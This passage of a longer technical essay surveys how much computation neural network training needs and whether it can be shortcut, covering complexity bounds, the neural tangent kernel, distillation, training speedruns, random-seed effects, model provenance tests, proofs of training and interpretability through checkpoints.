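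A neural network's loss is not convex. *Randomized Parallel Complexity of Weakly Convex Optimization* (Liu, 2026) extends the bounds to functions that may curve downward to a limited degree. The algorithm must find a point near which the function is almost flat, with a slope of at most ε. When the dimension is high enough, the number of rounds needed is proportional to 1/ε⁴, so halving ε takes 16 times as many rounds. This holds whether each round allows one question or polynomially many. Liu's proof uses a function whose variables are grouped so that the answers reveal nothing about one group until the algorithm has made progress on the previous ones. Parallel questions do help in one dimension, where an algorithm can close in on a point from both sides.

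These functions are built to be hard, and a training loss may be much easier. The theorems also assume that the algorithm can learn about the function only by querying it. A program that has the training code and data could in principle exploit their structure, as the formula for the linear case does.

### Hoang and Guerraoui's conjecture

In 2018, Lê Nguyên Hoang and Rachid Guerraoui conjectured that most data from the world have a large depth that parallel computers cannot remove. One of their examples in *Deep Learning Works in Practice. But Does it Work in Theory?* is an embryo, which takes months to develop from a genome of a few megabits. They connect the conjecture to the open question of whether P, the class of problems with efficient solutions, is larger than NC. NC contains the problems that a polynomial number of processors can solve in a time proportional to some power of log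 n, where n is the size of the input. Most computer scientists believe that P is larger, which would mean that some problems with efficient solutions are inherently sequential.

Hoang and Guerraoui argue that neural networks provide evidence for this belief. A network's input usually has fewer than a billion bits, and log₂ 10⁹ is about 30. They reason that if P and NC were equal, networks with far more than 30 layers should do little better than networks with 30, yet some networks kept improving beyond 1,200 layers. This evidence is weak because NC allows depth up to any fixed power of the logarithm, and 30² is 900. Extra layers may also help for other reasons, such as by making a network easier to train.

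The conjecture is unproven, and even a proof would not show whether training can be shortened. However, Hoang and Guerraoui expect that models that need longer computations to make a prediction would also take longer to train.

### Gradient descent as a general-purpose computer

Abbe and Sandon (2020) prove in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* that if any efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples, then a neural network trained by gradient descent on one example at a time can learn it about equally well in polynomial time. They construct the network's initial weights, rather than drawing them at random, so that the updates emulate the other algorithm. The same initial weights work for every function in the class. A method that could shorten all training runs would therefore speed up every efficient learning algorithm, as long as the time saved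 exceeded the overhead of the emulation.

The result fails for large batches when there is some noise in the gradients. Consider parity functions, which multiply together a secret subset of n inputs that are each +1 or −1. Two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so averaging over many examples leaves almost no trace of which subset is the right one. Abbe and Sandon bound the error rate of the trained network from below:

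error ≥ 1/2 − (J/σ) (1/m + C)^(1/4)

Here m is the batch size, σ the noise level and J the total size of the gradients when the labels are random. C measures how well one function from the class predicts another, and for random parities it is about 2⁻ⁿ. With a huge batch, the last factor is close to zero, and the network does hardly better than guessing. With m = 1, the bound is too weak to rule out learning. So in the worst case, a long series of small steps can learn things that a short series of large ones can't.

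Chatziafratis, Roughgarden and Wang (2018), in *On the Computational Power of Online Gradient Descent*, design the data instead of the initial weights. They use a weight of +1 for "true", −1 for "false" and 0 for a value not yet computed. A few chosen examples make gradient descent perform one logical operation, such as writing the NAND of two weights into a third. One pass over the dataset evaluates a whole circuit and copies its output back to the input, so each further pass applies the circuit again. Since a circuit with n bits can go through up to 2ⁿ states, a small dataset can produce an extremely long computation. Chatziafratis and colleagues prove that it is PSPACE-hard to decide whether the first weight ever becomes positive, so no general method can decide this in polynomial time if P and PSPACE differ.

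The result holds both for networks with one hidden layer and for support vector machines, which are simple linear classifiers. In a support vector machine, the weights stay close to a single best solution, which standard methods can find without following the training run. The circuit's computation takes place in small movements around that solution. So, as with behavior and exact weights, there is a shortcut to the approximate result but, unless P equals PSPACE, no general shortcut to the details.

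*Why ReLU?* (2026) shows that, for networks with polynomial activation functions, an efficient algorithm is unlikely to exist for determining even the sign of one coordinate of the exact gradient. Exact arithmetic makes this hard because squaring a number in each of 50 layers can multiply its number of digits by 2⁵⁰. Real training rounds every number to a fixed length, so each step remains fast to compute.

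These theorems leave open whether ordinary training has a shortcut. They show that some initial weights or datasets lead to hard computations, but web text was not chosen to be hard in this way. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) makes this limit explicit for full-batch gradient descent. Standard networks can represent parities, so some targets take more than polynomially many steps to learn, but most targets may still be easy. The PSPACE result also needs many passes over the same data. A language model reads most of its text only once, so simulating its training run takes polynomial time. It is not known whether a program can get the same result faster than that simulation.

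### Irreducible processes and deep results

Stephen Wolfram called a process computationally irreducible if no method finds its nth state faster than going through all n steps. Hervé Zwirn and Jean-Paul Delahaye looked for a precise definition, using cellular automata as their main example. Simulating n rows of the automaton called rule 158 takes about n² operations, but its rows follow a simple repeating pattern, so a program can write down the nth row directly in about n operations. Nobody knows such a method for rule 30.

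*Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) defines a process as irreducible if every program that computes its nth state for all n also produces, in order, data from which one can quickly obtain each earlier state. Requiring the program to pass through exactly the same states would be too strict, because it could go through slightly altered versions of them. Zwirn and Delahaye prove that no program for an irreducible process can beat the most efficient step-by-step simulation by more than a constant factor. They leave open the problem of proving that any particular process is irreducible, and list rule 30, rule 110 and the sequence of prime numbers as candidates.

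For training, the nth state would be the weights after n steps. If training were irreducible, no general program could skip ahead. The weights could still be shallow, because irreducibility is about a single program that works for every n, while depth is about one particular file. Zwirn and Delahaye illustrate the difference with a process whose states are each 0 or 1. Although computing the nth value might require going through all the earlier ones, the value is a single bit and so is never deep.

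In *Organized Complexity*, Delahaye and Vidal (2016) mention a short program that runs for a long time but prints only a thousand zeros, a shallow output. So even a proof that training is irreducible would not show that the resulting weights are deep without a further argument about those particular weights.

### Infinitely wide networks

One known shortcut replaces training with a formula. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler showed in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) that as the layers of a suitably scaled network become wider, each weight moves less and less during training. In the limit of infinite width, the output depends linearly on the weights, and the result of training with squared error has a closed form:

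f(x) = f₀(x) + k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ (y − f₀(X))

Here f₀ is the untrained network, X the training inputs and y their labels. K is a table with one row and one column per training example. Each entry measures how strongly a training step on one example changes the output for another. The entries of the vector k(x) measure how strongly a step on each training example changes the output for a new input x.

With 50,000 images, K has 2.5 billion entries, and solving the equations takes about 4 × 10¹³ operations, which a modern GPU can do in seconds once K has been computed. The formula doesn't shorten the computation for language models. If each of Olmo 3 32B's 5.5 trillion tokens were treated as one example, K would have about 3 × 10²⁵ entries, and just computing them would take more operations than the whole training run.

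The formula also makes different predictions from a real trained network. In *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019), it reached 77 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, about six points below the corresponding finite network. It gives the outputs of an idealized network and does not reproduce the weights of a real one.

### Predicting weights and copying behavior

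Another idea is to train one network to output the weights of others. In *Parameter Prediction for Unseen Deep Architectures* (2021), Knyazev, Drozdzal and colleagues built a network that produces all 24 million weights of an image classifier in less than a second. The classifier, with no training of its own, labeled about 60 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly, far fewer than with ordinary training.

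More recently, in *Drag-and-Drop LLMs* (2025), Liang, Tang and colleagues generated small additions to an existing language model from a handful of prompts for a new task. They report up to 12,000 times less overhead than full fine-tuning, and better results on new tasks than the trained additions they compared against. Their method aims for good performance on a task. The reported saving excludes the computation used to train the generator and the language model.

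Distillation trains a student network to imitate the probabilities that a teacher network assigns to all possible answers. These contain more information per example than the correct answer alone. The Qwen3 Technical Report (2025), on a family of models from Alibaba, compares distillation with reinforcement learning for improving a model with eight billion weights. Reinforcement learning brought the model to 67.6 percent on a mathematics competition in 17,920 GPU-hours, while distillation from a larger model brought it to 74.4 percent in 1,800.

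That tenfold saving requires a teacher. A program that starts from the data alone has to train the teacher first, which usually takes more computation than training the student directly. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge et al., 2025) concludes that ordinary training is generally the better choice when there is only one student and the teacher doesn't exist yet. Distillation shows that the student's behavior is relatively shallow given the teacher's weights, which already contain the result of a long computation.

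### Speedruns and yearly gains

Better training methods do start from data. In a public competition organized by the researcher Keller Jordan, participants train a small language model on eight H100 GPUs until it reaches a loss of 3.28 on held-out web text. Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, needed 45 minutes and 10 billion tokens to reach that loss. By January 2025, the record was just under three minutes, with about 0.73 billion tokens. Since the batches were about the same size, the chain of updates also became roughly 14 times shorter.

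Karpathy reported a similar result for the largest GPT-2 in January 2026. His program nanochat took about three hours on eight H100s, at a cost of about $73, to train a model that matched GPT-2's average score on a set of standard tests. He estimates that the original training run took a week and cost $43,000, so the cost fell about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold per year. Part of the drop comes from cheaper and faster chips, which do not reduce the number of operations, and part comes from better data. The makers of the training text filtered it with the help of a much larger language model, so the data already reflects part of that model's training.

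Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the computation language models needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace the sources of a published estimate of a 22,000-fold gain over the same years. Small experiments and published results accounted for less than a factor of 100. They could explain a factor of 6,930 only by extrapolating to large models, and most of that came from the switch from older recurrent networks to transformers, the architecture behind GPT. The gain therefore depends on the scale at which it is measured, and has been much smaller for small models.

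A training script that reaches the same loss with less work than an older recipe lowers the best known upper bound on the behavior's depth without changing the depth itself, provided that loss is the measure of similarity and both start from the same data. If the work required fell 2.5-fold per year, the bound for a model like Olmo 3 32B would fall from 10²⁴ operations to about 10²² in five years.

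None of these methods produces the original weights, because the speedruns change the architecture, the optimizer or the data. The only known ways to speed up an exact replay are faster chips and software that keep every rounding the same, and these leave the number of operations almost unchanged. For the exact weights of an ordinary run, the best known upper bound on relative depth, at significance levels too low to admit the compressed file, is still about the work of the original training. The bound for similar behavior is lower and falling, but a stricter definition of "similar" would raise it somewhat, since two networks with the same loss can still answer many prompts differently.

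## Accidents of training and the traces they leave

Proteins that do the same job in different species can differ by several percent. Bennett calls such differences frozen accidents, meaning evolutionary outcomes that could just as easily have been different but have been copied ever since. He estimates that they take up at least several percent of a genome's coding capacity.

Training a network involves choices that the task leaves open, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. If a random seed generates these choices, they add only a few bits to the training recipe, but they can affect every final weight. Some of these accidents change what the network does, while others only leave marks that identify the run it came from.

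### Changing one run slightly

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) measured how much a single accident matters. They trained an image classifier up to a chosen step and made two copies. They changed the weights of one copy slightly, then trained both to the end on the same batches with all other randomness fixed. Any difference between the final networks had to come from that change. They expressed the size of the change as a fraction of the size of the starting weights.

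The distance between two sets of weights is hard to interpret, because very different weights can compute the same function. Kwok and colleagues therefore also looked at the networks on the straight line between the two results. Mixing the weights θ and θ′ in proportions α and 1 − α gives such a network. The barrier is the largest amount by which its loss exceeds the same mixture of the two original losses:

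barrier = max over α of [ L(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αL(θ) − (1 − α)L(θ′) ]

Two networks are linearly mode connected if the barrier between them is close to zero. Researchers usually take this as a sign that both runs ended in the same valley of the loss and reached the same kind of solution.

Two networks can compute the same function and still have a high barrier between them. For example, a network with two hidden neurons that outputs max(0, w₁x) + max(0, w₂x) computes the absolute value of x when w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1. Swapping the two weights doesn't change the function, but halfway between the original network and the swapped one, both weights are zero, and so is every output. A fair comparison therefore requires reordering the neurons of one network to match those of the other.

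Kwok and colleagues found that changing the starting weights of ResNet-20, a small classifier, by 0.01 percent, or changing just one weight, produced a large barrier between the trained copies. The same changes had much less effect when made only 0.5 percent of the way through training. After the halfway point, only changes of about 10 percent still produced a barrier. Reordering the neurons did not lower the barriers, so the copies had probably learned different functions, although a better matching method might find an order that lowers them.

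Networks were more stable when they were wider and shallower, or when their learning rate rose more slowly at the start of training. Combining the two still did not remove the barriers for changes made at the very beginning.

The distance between the copies did not grow exponentially, as it would if every step multiplied a small difference by about the same factor. The final distance between two runs therefore isn't enough to infer λ, the exponent that determines whether computing many training steps in parallel is worthwhile.

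Pretrained networks are orders of magnitude more stable during fine-tuning than networks that start from random weights. But more pretraining doesn't always help. For the language model BERT, the checkpoint with the most pretraining had the largest barriers on two of five tasks, and OLMo showed a similar effect on math problems.

Runs that start from different random weights can reach matching solutions. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) reports straight paths between independently trained GPT-2 models along which loss increases little or not at all. Finding these paths required accounting for more symmetries than the order of neurons. Some of the differences between independent runs may therefore be only differences in labeling.

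*Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) shows that very wide networks can have low barriers between them without reordering their neurons, if one rescales the averaged network's outputs. The averaged network then gives the same answers as a committee of the two originals. A low barrier between such networks is weaker evidence that both work in the same way, since a committee can also combine two different solutions.

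### Equal scores with different answers

A tiny change during training can alter many of a language model's answers without changing its score. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026), a perturbation of 10⁻⁵ at step 2,000 changed 28 of 200 answers on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, while accuracy stayed at 56.0 percent. A perturbation of the same size at step 4,000 changed none. The sensitive periods were short and recurred across seeds and model sizes.

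A new seed is a much larger change, since it alters both the starting weights and how the text is divided into batches. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues compared ten runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. All runs used the same code, settings and text, and took 143,000 steps. Accuracy hardly varied between seeds, and the main phases of learning came at about the same time. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal values also extracted about the same amount of grammatical information from each model.

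Individual answers varied much more. To measure agreement between seeds, van der Wal and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there until the end. On a test with four options, where two models would agree by chance a quarter of the time, a kappa of 0.5 means they choose the same answer to about 62 percent of the questions. Kappa may have peaked early because all the models at first gave the same wrong answers.

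*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found a similar pattern in the probabilities that models assign to the next token. The predictions of models trained from different seeds first became more alike, then rapidly less alike, then slowly more alike again. Larger models reconverged faster, while smaller ones never did. Agreement was highest on frequent words and on function words such as "the" and "of", so different seeds lead to similar predictions mainly where the training text has many examples.

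A network rebuilt with almost any seed will match the original's accuracy, but for models of this size, changing the seed alone is enough to change some of its answers.

Sometimes a seed ruins a run. Two of the fifty PolyPythias runs, both with 410 million weights, had sudden jumps in loss and ended with unusually low accuracy. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) describes four runs that differed only in their seed. Two of them diverged, meaning their loss rose and stayed high. The paper attributes such failures to noise that the researchers had added to the text. On clean text, none of 20 seeds diverged, so the seed mattered only because the noise had made divergence possible.

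### When a seed decides whether a capability appears

A skill that seems to appear suddenly in larger models may depend on luck at each model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) used hundreds of random seeds to train small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, one that handled the longer numbers well and one that mostly failed.

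Once a model was large enough to learn the skill, the share of successful runs rose gradually with size. Someone who trains only one model at each size can still see a sudden jump if one run happens to fail and the run at the next size up succeeds. With a different seed, the same sizes may show steady improvement.

Repeating a full pretraining run many times would have cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues started from an existing language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They reset its last attention layer and output layer to random values, then continued training on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They used 80 seeds for each mixture.

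| Share of MMLU in the training mix | Scores of the 80 versions |
|---|---|
| 5 percent | mostly near zero |
| 10 percent | one cluster near zero, another at 25 percent or above |
| more than 20 percent | all around 25 percent or above |

Guessing gives 25 percent, so a score near zero means the model did not answer in the required format. Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is three times as large, reached at least about 25 percent with every seed when the mix contained 10 percent MMLU. The two clusters also appeared in the loss, so they did not come merely from scoring answers as right or wrong.

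In this experiment, the seeds mostly determined whether a partly reset model relearned an answer format, which is a modest capability. But the data and code alone did not determine the outcome near the threshold, so explaining why one model has such a skill and another lacks it may require citing the seed.

### Reading a model's descent from its weights

Two copies of a newspaper in different dispensers match because they were printed together, although neither affected the other. Bennett uses this example to show how information can spread from a common origin. Shared accidents of training are likewise evidence that two models have a common descent. Similar behavior is much weaker evidence, because independent models trained on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its own derivative, as Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues show in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership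 Inference* (2025).

The order of neurons within a layer is a useful accident for this purpose. A layer with 1,000 neurons has 1,000! (1,000 factorial) possible orders, all of which work equally well. The random starting weights determine which order a network has, and ordinary fine-tuning largely preserves it.

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, pair each neuron in one model with a similar neuron in another and check whether the partners occupy the same positions. If the models started from independent random weights, every pairing is equally likely. The test therefore gives an exact p-value whatever data the models were trained on. This p-value is the probability that chance would produce a match at least as good as the one observed.

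Among 21 models with the architecture of Meta's Llama 2, the test correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One of the models, Llemma, had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from Mistral, descends from Llama 2-70B.

Anyone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat this test by shuffling the neurons, which leaves the model's outputs unchanged. Zhu and colleagues developed a second test that first aligns the neurons by how they respond. Its output is no longer an exact p-value, but it behaved like one on 141 independent pairs of models, and the test works even if the two architectures differ. They used it to identify which layers of Llama 3.1-8B Meta had used to build the smaller Llama 3.2 models.

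Common descent between two models is not evidence of logical depth, because Zhu and colleagues define two models as related even if they share only their random starting weights, which take almost no time to generate.

### Traces of the data order

Kuditipudi and colleagues use the order of the training data instead of the order of neurons. Language models assign slightly higher probabilities to text from late in training than to text from early in training. The researchers compare this to a palimpsest, a parchment on which traces of erased writing remain under the new text.

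Suppose a developer, Alice, suspects that Bob's model derives from hers. She takes a sample of her training examples and measures the probability that Bob's model assigns to each. She calculates the rank correlation ρ between those probabilities and the examples' positions in her training run. Because she shuffled her data at random, the probabilities from a model independent of her run can correlate with that order only by chance.

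The correlation is usually tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, but a large sample makes it significant. For n examples, the test statistic is

t = ρ √((n − 2)/(1 − ρ²))

With ρ = 0.01 and 10,000 examples, t is about 1, and a value at least that large occurs by chance roughly one time in six. With a million examples, t is about 10, and the probability falls below 10⁻²². Much of the noise comes from some texts being easier to predict than others. Subtracting an unrelated model's log-probabilities removes part of this noise and cuts the number of examples needed by a factor of about ten.

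Kuditipudi and colleagues ran the test on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models, and the p-value was at most about 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. In the three weakest cases, fine-tuning had also made the model much worse at predicting the original training text. After another 2.3 trillion tokens of pretraining, an OLMo model still showed the order of its first pass through the data, with a p-value below 10⁻⁴.

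If Alice has only Bob's published text, the test needs more text or more computation. One version counts phrases that Bob's text shares with each batch of her training data and needs several hundred thousand tokens. Another version repeats the last part of her training run with the data in a different order, then checks whether the original model assigns Bob's text an unusually high probability. For small models trained on children's stories, 320 tokens were enough for a p-value below 10⁻³. This version stopped working after Bob fine-tuned the model on as little as 1 percent of the original amount of data.

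All of these tests require the original data order, which most companies keep secret. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose the order of only part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles.

### What training preserves and erases

*What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* contrasts the sun with the earth. The sun's ratio of hydrogen to helium is evidence of its age, but its hot, turbulent gas quickly destroys details such as the positions of past sunspots. The solid earth preserves far more of its past. Bennett's argument concerns physical systems, so it applies to a network's weights only by analogy, but the analogy helps separate traces that last from those that further training removes.

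In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) found both kinds of trace in one model. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on questions and answers about 16,000 famous people, in six stages that each covered different people. They replaced each name with a made-up alias so that the model could not use what it had learned before fine-tuning. After the six stages, they asked the model a new kind of question about each alias and recorded its activations, the numbers the network computes internally as it processes text.

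In a suitable two-dimensional projection, the average activations for the six stages lay on a straight line in the order of training. A simple classifier using the activations could distinguish first-stage aliases from last-stage aliases with about 90 percent accuracy, even for aliases it had not seen. In a two-stage version, the researchers fine-tuned the model to name the stage in which an alias had appeared, and it was right about 80 percent of the time.

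A stage's position on the line mainly reflects how recently the model saw its data, since training on an early stage again moved that stage to the recent end. More training on a stage also moved it toward that end. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested whether the classifier was only detecting stronger activations or more confident answers, but these differences did not fully explain its accuracy.

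The researchers then trained the model for 30 more passes on all six stages mixed together. The classifier's accuracy fell to about 63 percent, still above the 50 percent expected from guessing. They suggest that gradient descent puts no pressure on the model to remove a distinction that doesn't interfere with the task. If so, the order of the stages persisted much as a frozen accident does in a genome.

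Information about single examples was weaker and did not last. In another experiment, the model saw every person in both training stages, but with different questions in each. A classifier could identify the stage in which a given question had appeared with only about 60 percent accuracy, and this signal vanished after mixed training. All the models had at most eight billion weights, and the experiments covered only fine-tuning, so pretraining may behave differently.

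The weights of a recent model are too small to hold most of its training text, so most of that text can't be recovered from them. Even with both compressed, the weights of Olmo 3 32B could hold only about 2 percent of its corpus. Weights can still contain particular passages word for word, and language models do sometimes repeat training text verbatim. GPT-3's weights take up about three times as much space as its compressed training data, so size alone doesn't rule out recovering all of it, though this doesn't show that anyone could.

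A trace may identify an accident of training uniquely and still be useless for finding it. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) cites work showing that language models can retain fingerprints of their training seed. Suppose someone has a model, its corpus and the shuffling code, but not the seed that set the data order. They could generate the order for each possible seed and apply the test of Kuditipudi and colleagues. In one case, that test reached a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰, which is small enough to single out the right seed among 2¹²⁸ candidates. Trying all of the roughly four billion 32-bit seeds would be a large but feasible computation, while trying every 128-bit seed is infeasible. Unless a better method exists, a model trained with a 128-bit seed is cryptic, since nobody can recover this part of its short recipe.

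### Checking a claimed history

The p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰ came from pythia-2.8b-deduped, a model that many researchers use to study training. According to its documentation, it was trained on a version of the Pile text collection without duplicates, but Kuditipudi and colleagues found that it had almost certainly been trained on the version with duplicates.

Developers can also keep records that let others check a training run. In 2021, Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed a scheme for this called proof-of-learning. The developer saves checkpoints along with the batches used between them. A checker then reruns training from some of these checkpoints and compares each result with the next saved checkpoint.

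For Olmo 3 32B, saving the weights every 1,000 steps would produce about 656 checkpoints and take up 42 TB, or several times that if the optimizer's running averages were saved too. Rerunning seven of the segments between checkpoints, about 1 percent of the total, would take some 11,000 GPU-hours. If the developer had faked a tenth of the segments, a random check of seven would find a fake about half the time, but if only one were fake, the chance would be about 1 percent. A random check could easily miss a small but important change, such as a short period of training on undisclosed data.

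Because of rounding, the rerun won't match the record exactly unless training is bitwise reproducible, so the checker has to accept small differences. Later researchers exploited this tolerance to construct false records using less computation than real training takes.

Proof-of-training-data, which Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed in 2023, uses the same recency effect as the palimpsest test. The developer hands over the data, the code and the checkpoints, and the checker tests whether each checkpoint is unusually good at predicting the data it has supposedly just trained on. Measuring losses on a sample takes much less computation than repeating the training, but a few undeclared examples would hardly affect the result.

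With a cryptographic proof of training, the checker doesn't need to see the data or the weights. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the data without revealing them. Software then translates the arithmetic of training into equations and produces a short proof that all of them hold. Kaizen, a system from 2024, took about 15 minutes to prove each training step for an image network with ten million weights and batches of 16 pictures. Checking the proof took a fraction of a second. At that rate, it would take almost 19 years to prove as many steps as there were in Olmo 3 32B's training, even for this small network.

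A valid proof of this kind shows that a particular recipe produces a particular set of weights. Like a replay, it gives only an upper bound on the weights' depth relative to the data.

The proof also covers only the run that produced the released model. If a team tries a hundred seeds and releases the one model that acquired a certain skill, it can prove that this run was genuine without mentioning the other 99. Confirming every update still doesn't show which examples gave the model the skill, or how its weights produce a particular answer.

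## What a training history can and cannot explain

Even a complete and verified training history may not explain much about the network it produced. Lillicrap and Kording think such a history is the best explanation available for now, because people understand the rules that produce a network far better than they understand the network itself.

They count only a compact description as understanding. The papers that introduced AlexNet, an image recognizer, and AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, describe the training recipe compactly. These papers give the architecture, loss, learning rule and optimization method in a few equations, and only point to the data. Nobody has described the finished networks so compactly. By 2019, researchers could shrink image recognizers through distillation, but the smaller networks still needed about 100,000 weights, and people could not make sense of those either.

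Lillicrap and Kording add that the weights alone are useful only for the task the network already performs. Someone who knows the architecture, the loss and the learning rule can build variants for other tasks. They therefore advise neuroscientists to ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works.

A learning rule can't explain any particular answer, because much the same equations produce a cat recognizer or a Go player, depending on the data. Lillicrap and Kording concede that people may one day understand a trained image network. Physicists can summarize a gas by its temperature and pressure without tracking its atoms. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that brains allow such a summary, since gas atoms are interchangeable, while each brain cell may be unique and have a memory that goes back to birth. That is a reason for doubt, but not proof that no summary exists.

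### Asking why a network works the way it does

The computer scientist Naomi Saphra wants to explain networks by the course of their training as well as by the rules of that training. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), she says that most researchers who look inside language models ask how a model works, while she asks why it works that way. They may find a neuron that activates whenever the model is about to write French without learning why the model has it. The biologist Ernst Mayr drew a similar distinction in 1961 between the proximate causes of a bird's migration, such as the shortening days and the bird's response to them, and the ultimate causes, which lie in the evolution that gave its species this response.

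Saphra's *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023) criticizes studies that examine only the final weights. A structure in those weights may have lost its purpose during training, like the human tailbone, or may never have had one. For example, some image classifiers have neurons that respond strongly only to pictures of one class, such as cats. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that preventing these neurons from forming during training improves the classifier, even though they look essential.

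Her own example concerns text classifiers that she and her colleagues trained repeatedly with different seeds. The classifiers fell into clusters on the loss surface, and a model's cluster predicted how it would generalize to new text. The researchers suspected that the runs had ended in different valleys, but they couldn't rule out from the final weights alone that one cluster consisted of slow runs that would have joined the other with more training. They looked at checkpoints to find out. Models near the center of either cluster became more strongly connected to it as training went on, so runs could get trapped. Some other models moved to the cluster that generalized better.

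Saphra also describes the limits of her approach. Some claims about a model need no history, just as people knew that hearts pump blood long before they knew about evolution. Watching a training run shows only the order of events, so a causal claim may still need an experiment.

Biderman, Khan and colleagues, including Saphra, argue in *Position* (2026) that an account of the training process is more general than an account of one set of weights, because it can apply to every model the process produces. They judge progress by whether researchers can predict a property of a model before training ends, redirect a run that is going wrong, and design a procedure that reliably produces the properties they want. In one study they cite, a language model's intermediate checkpoints were better predictors of what it would finally memorize than smaller, fully trained models were. But Biderman and colleagues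 warn that these abilities don't guarantee understanding. Someone could extrapolate a curve from past runs, or try settings until one works, without knowing why the curve holds or the setting works.

### Features across training checkpoints

Interpretability research has mostly described the mechanisms networks learn and has done less to explain how they form, according to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026). Developmental interpretability studies that formation. Its central claim, as described in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), is that many properties that are hard to analyze in a single checkpoint can be understood by studying how they develop.

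Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-training*, followed individual features through training. A feature is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to something recognizable in the text, such as a plural noun. The usual tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder, which learns a dictionary of features and rebuilds each activation from a small number of them. Features are hard to follow if each checkpoint has a separate dictionary. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) explains that dictionaries trained with different seeds contain partly different features, so matching them is error-prone.

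Ge and colleagues instead trained a crosscoder, which is a single dictionary for all checkpoints:

a_θ(x) ≈ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) d_θ,ᵢ + b_θ

Here a_θ(x) is the activation of checkpoint θ at a given point in a text x, and b_θ is a constant. Feature i responds to the text with strength fᵢ(x), which is the same for all checkpoints, but its direction d_θ,ᵢ can change from one checkpoint to the next. If the length of d_θ,ᵢ is close to zero, the feature is practically absent at that checkpoint.

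The researchers studied a middle layer in each of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion weights, at 32 of the 154 public checkpoints. Some features already existed in the random starting weights and gradually faded. Most others began to form around training step 1,000 of 143,000. At about the same time, most features turned to a direction almost perpendicular to their earlier one. Once formed, most features lasted for more than 60 percent of the checkpoints.

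The loss fell quickly before step 1,000, although few new features had formed. Ge and colleagues found that the model was learning how often each token occurs and which tokens tend to follow which. By step 1,000, the loss was close to the lowest value that these frequencies alone allow. The researchers therefore divide training into a statistical learning phase and a feature learning phase.

In the larger model, features that respond to the preceding token arose between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which help the model continue a sequence it has seen earlier in the text, mostly arose between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This order is plausible because earlier research found that the mechanism for continuing sequences depends on information about preceding tokens. But complexity and timing were only loosely related overall. When a language model rated the complexity of 100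 features, the ratings had a correlation of 0.309 with the step at which each feature peaked, so timing accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the ratings.

Ge and colleagues also estimated how much each feature helps the model choose the right verb in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". Features for plural nouns formed first, and features that mark the end of phrases like "near the desk" formed later. In this and two other simple tasks, removing a few dozen features disrupted the model's performance, and keeping only a few dozen recovered it. These experiments show which features a checkpoint uses, but not whether the later features needed the earlier ones to form, because the researchers did not intervene in the training.

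### What makes a history explanatory

Putting stages in order doesn't by itself explain the last one. *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), by the philosopher Carl Hempel, examines what else is necessary. Hempel calls an account genetic if it presents an event as the final stage of a development. One of his examples is the sale of indulgences in Luther's youth. In the ninth century, a pope promised absolution to those who died fighting Islam. Later popes extended the benefit to people who paid for a soldier, and when the crusades declined, the Church found new ways to raise money through indulgences.

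In Hempel's view, a general principle has to connect each stage to the next and make the next at least reasonably probable. Here, one such principle is that people tend to repeat what has worked. A yearbook's list of events lacks such connections, so it explains nothing. Historians also have to add facts that the earlier stages don't explain, such as the crusades.

The fall of a stone fully meets Hempel's standard, because strict laws connect its position and speed at each moment with those at the next. A training run does too, because the update rule determines the next weights from the current ones and the batch. The batches are the additional facts the explanation needs. Yet reading a log of all 656,000 updates of Olmo 3 32B would hardly help anyone understand the model.

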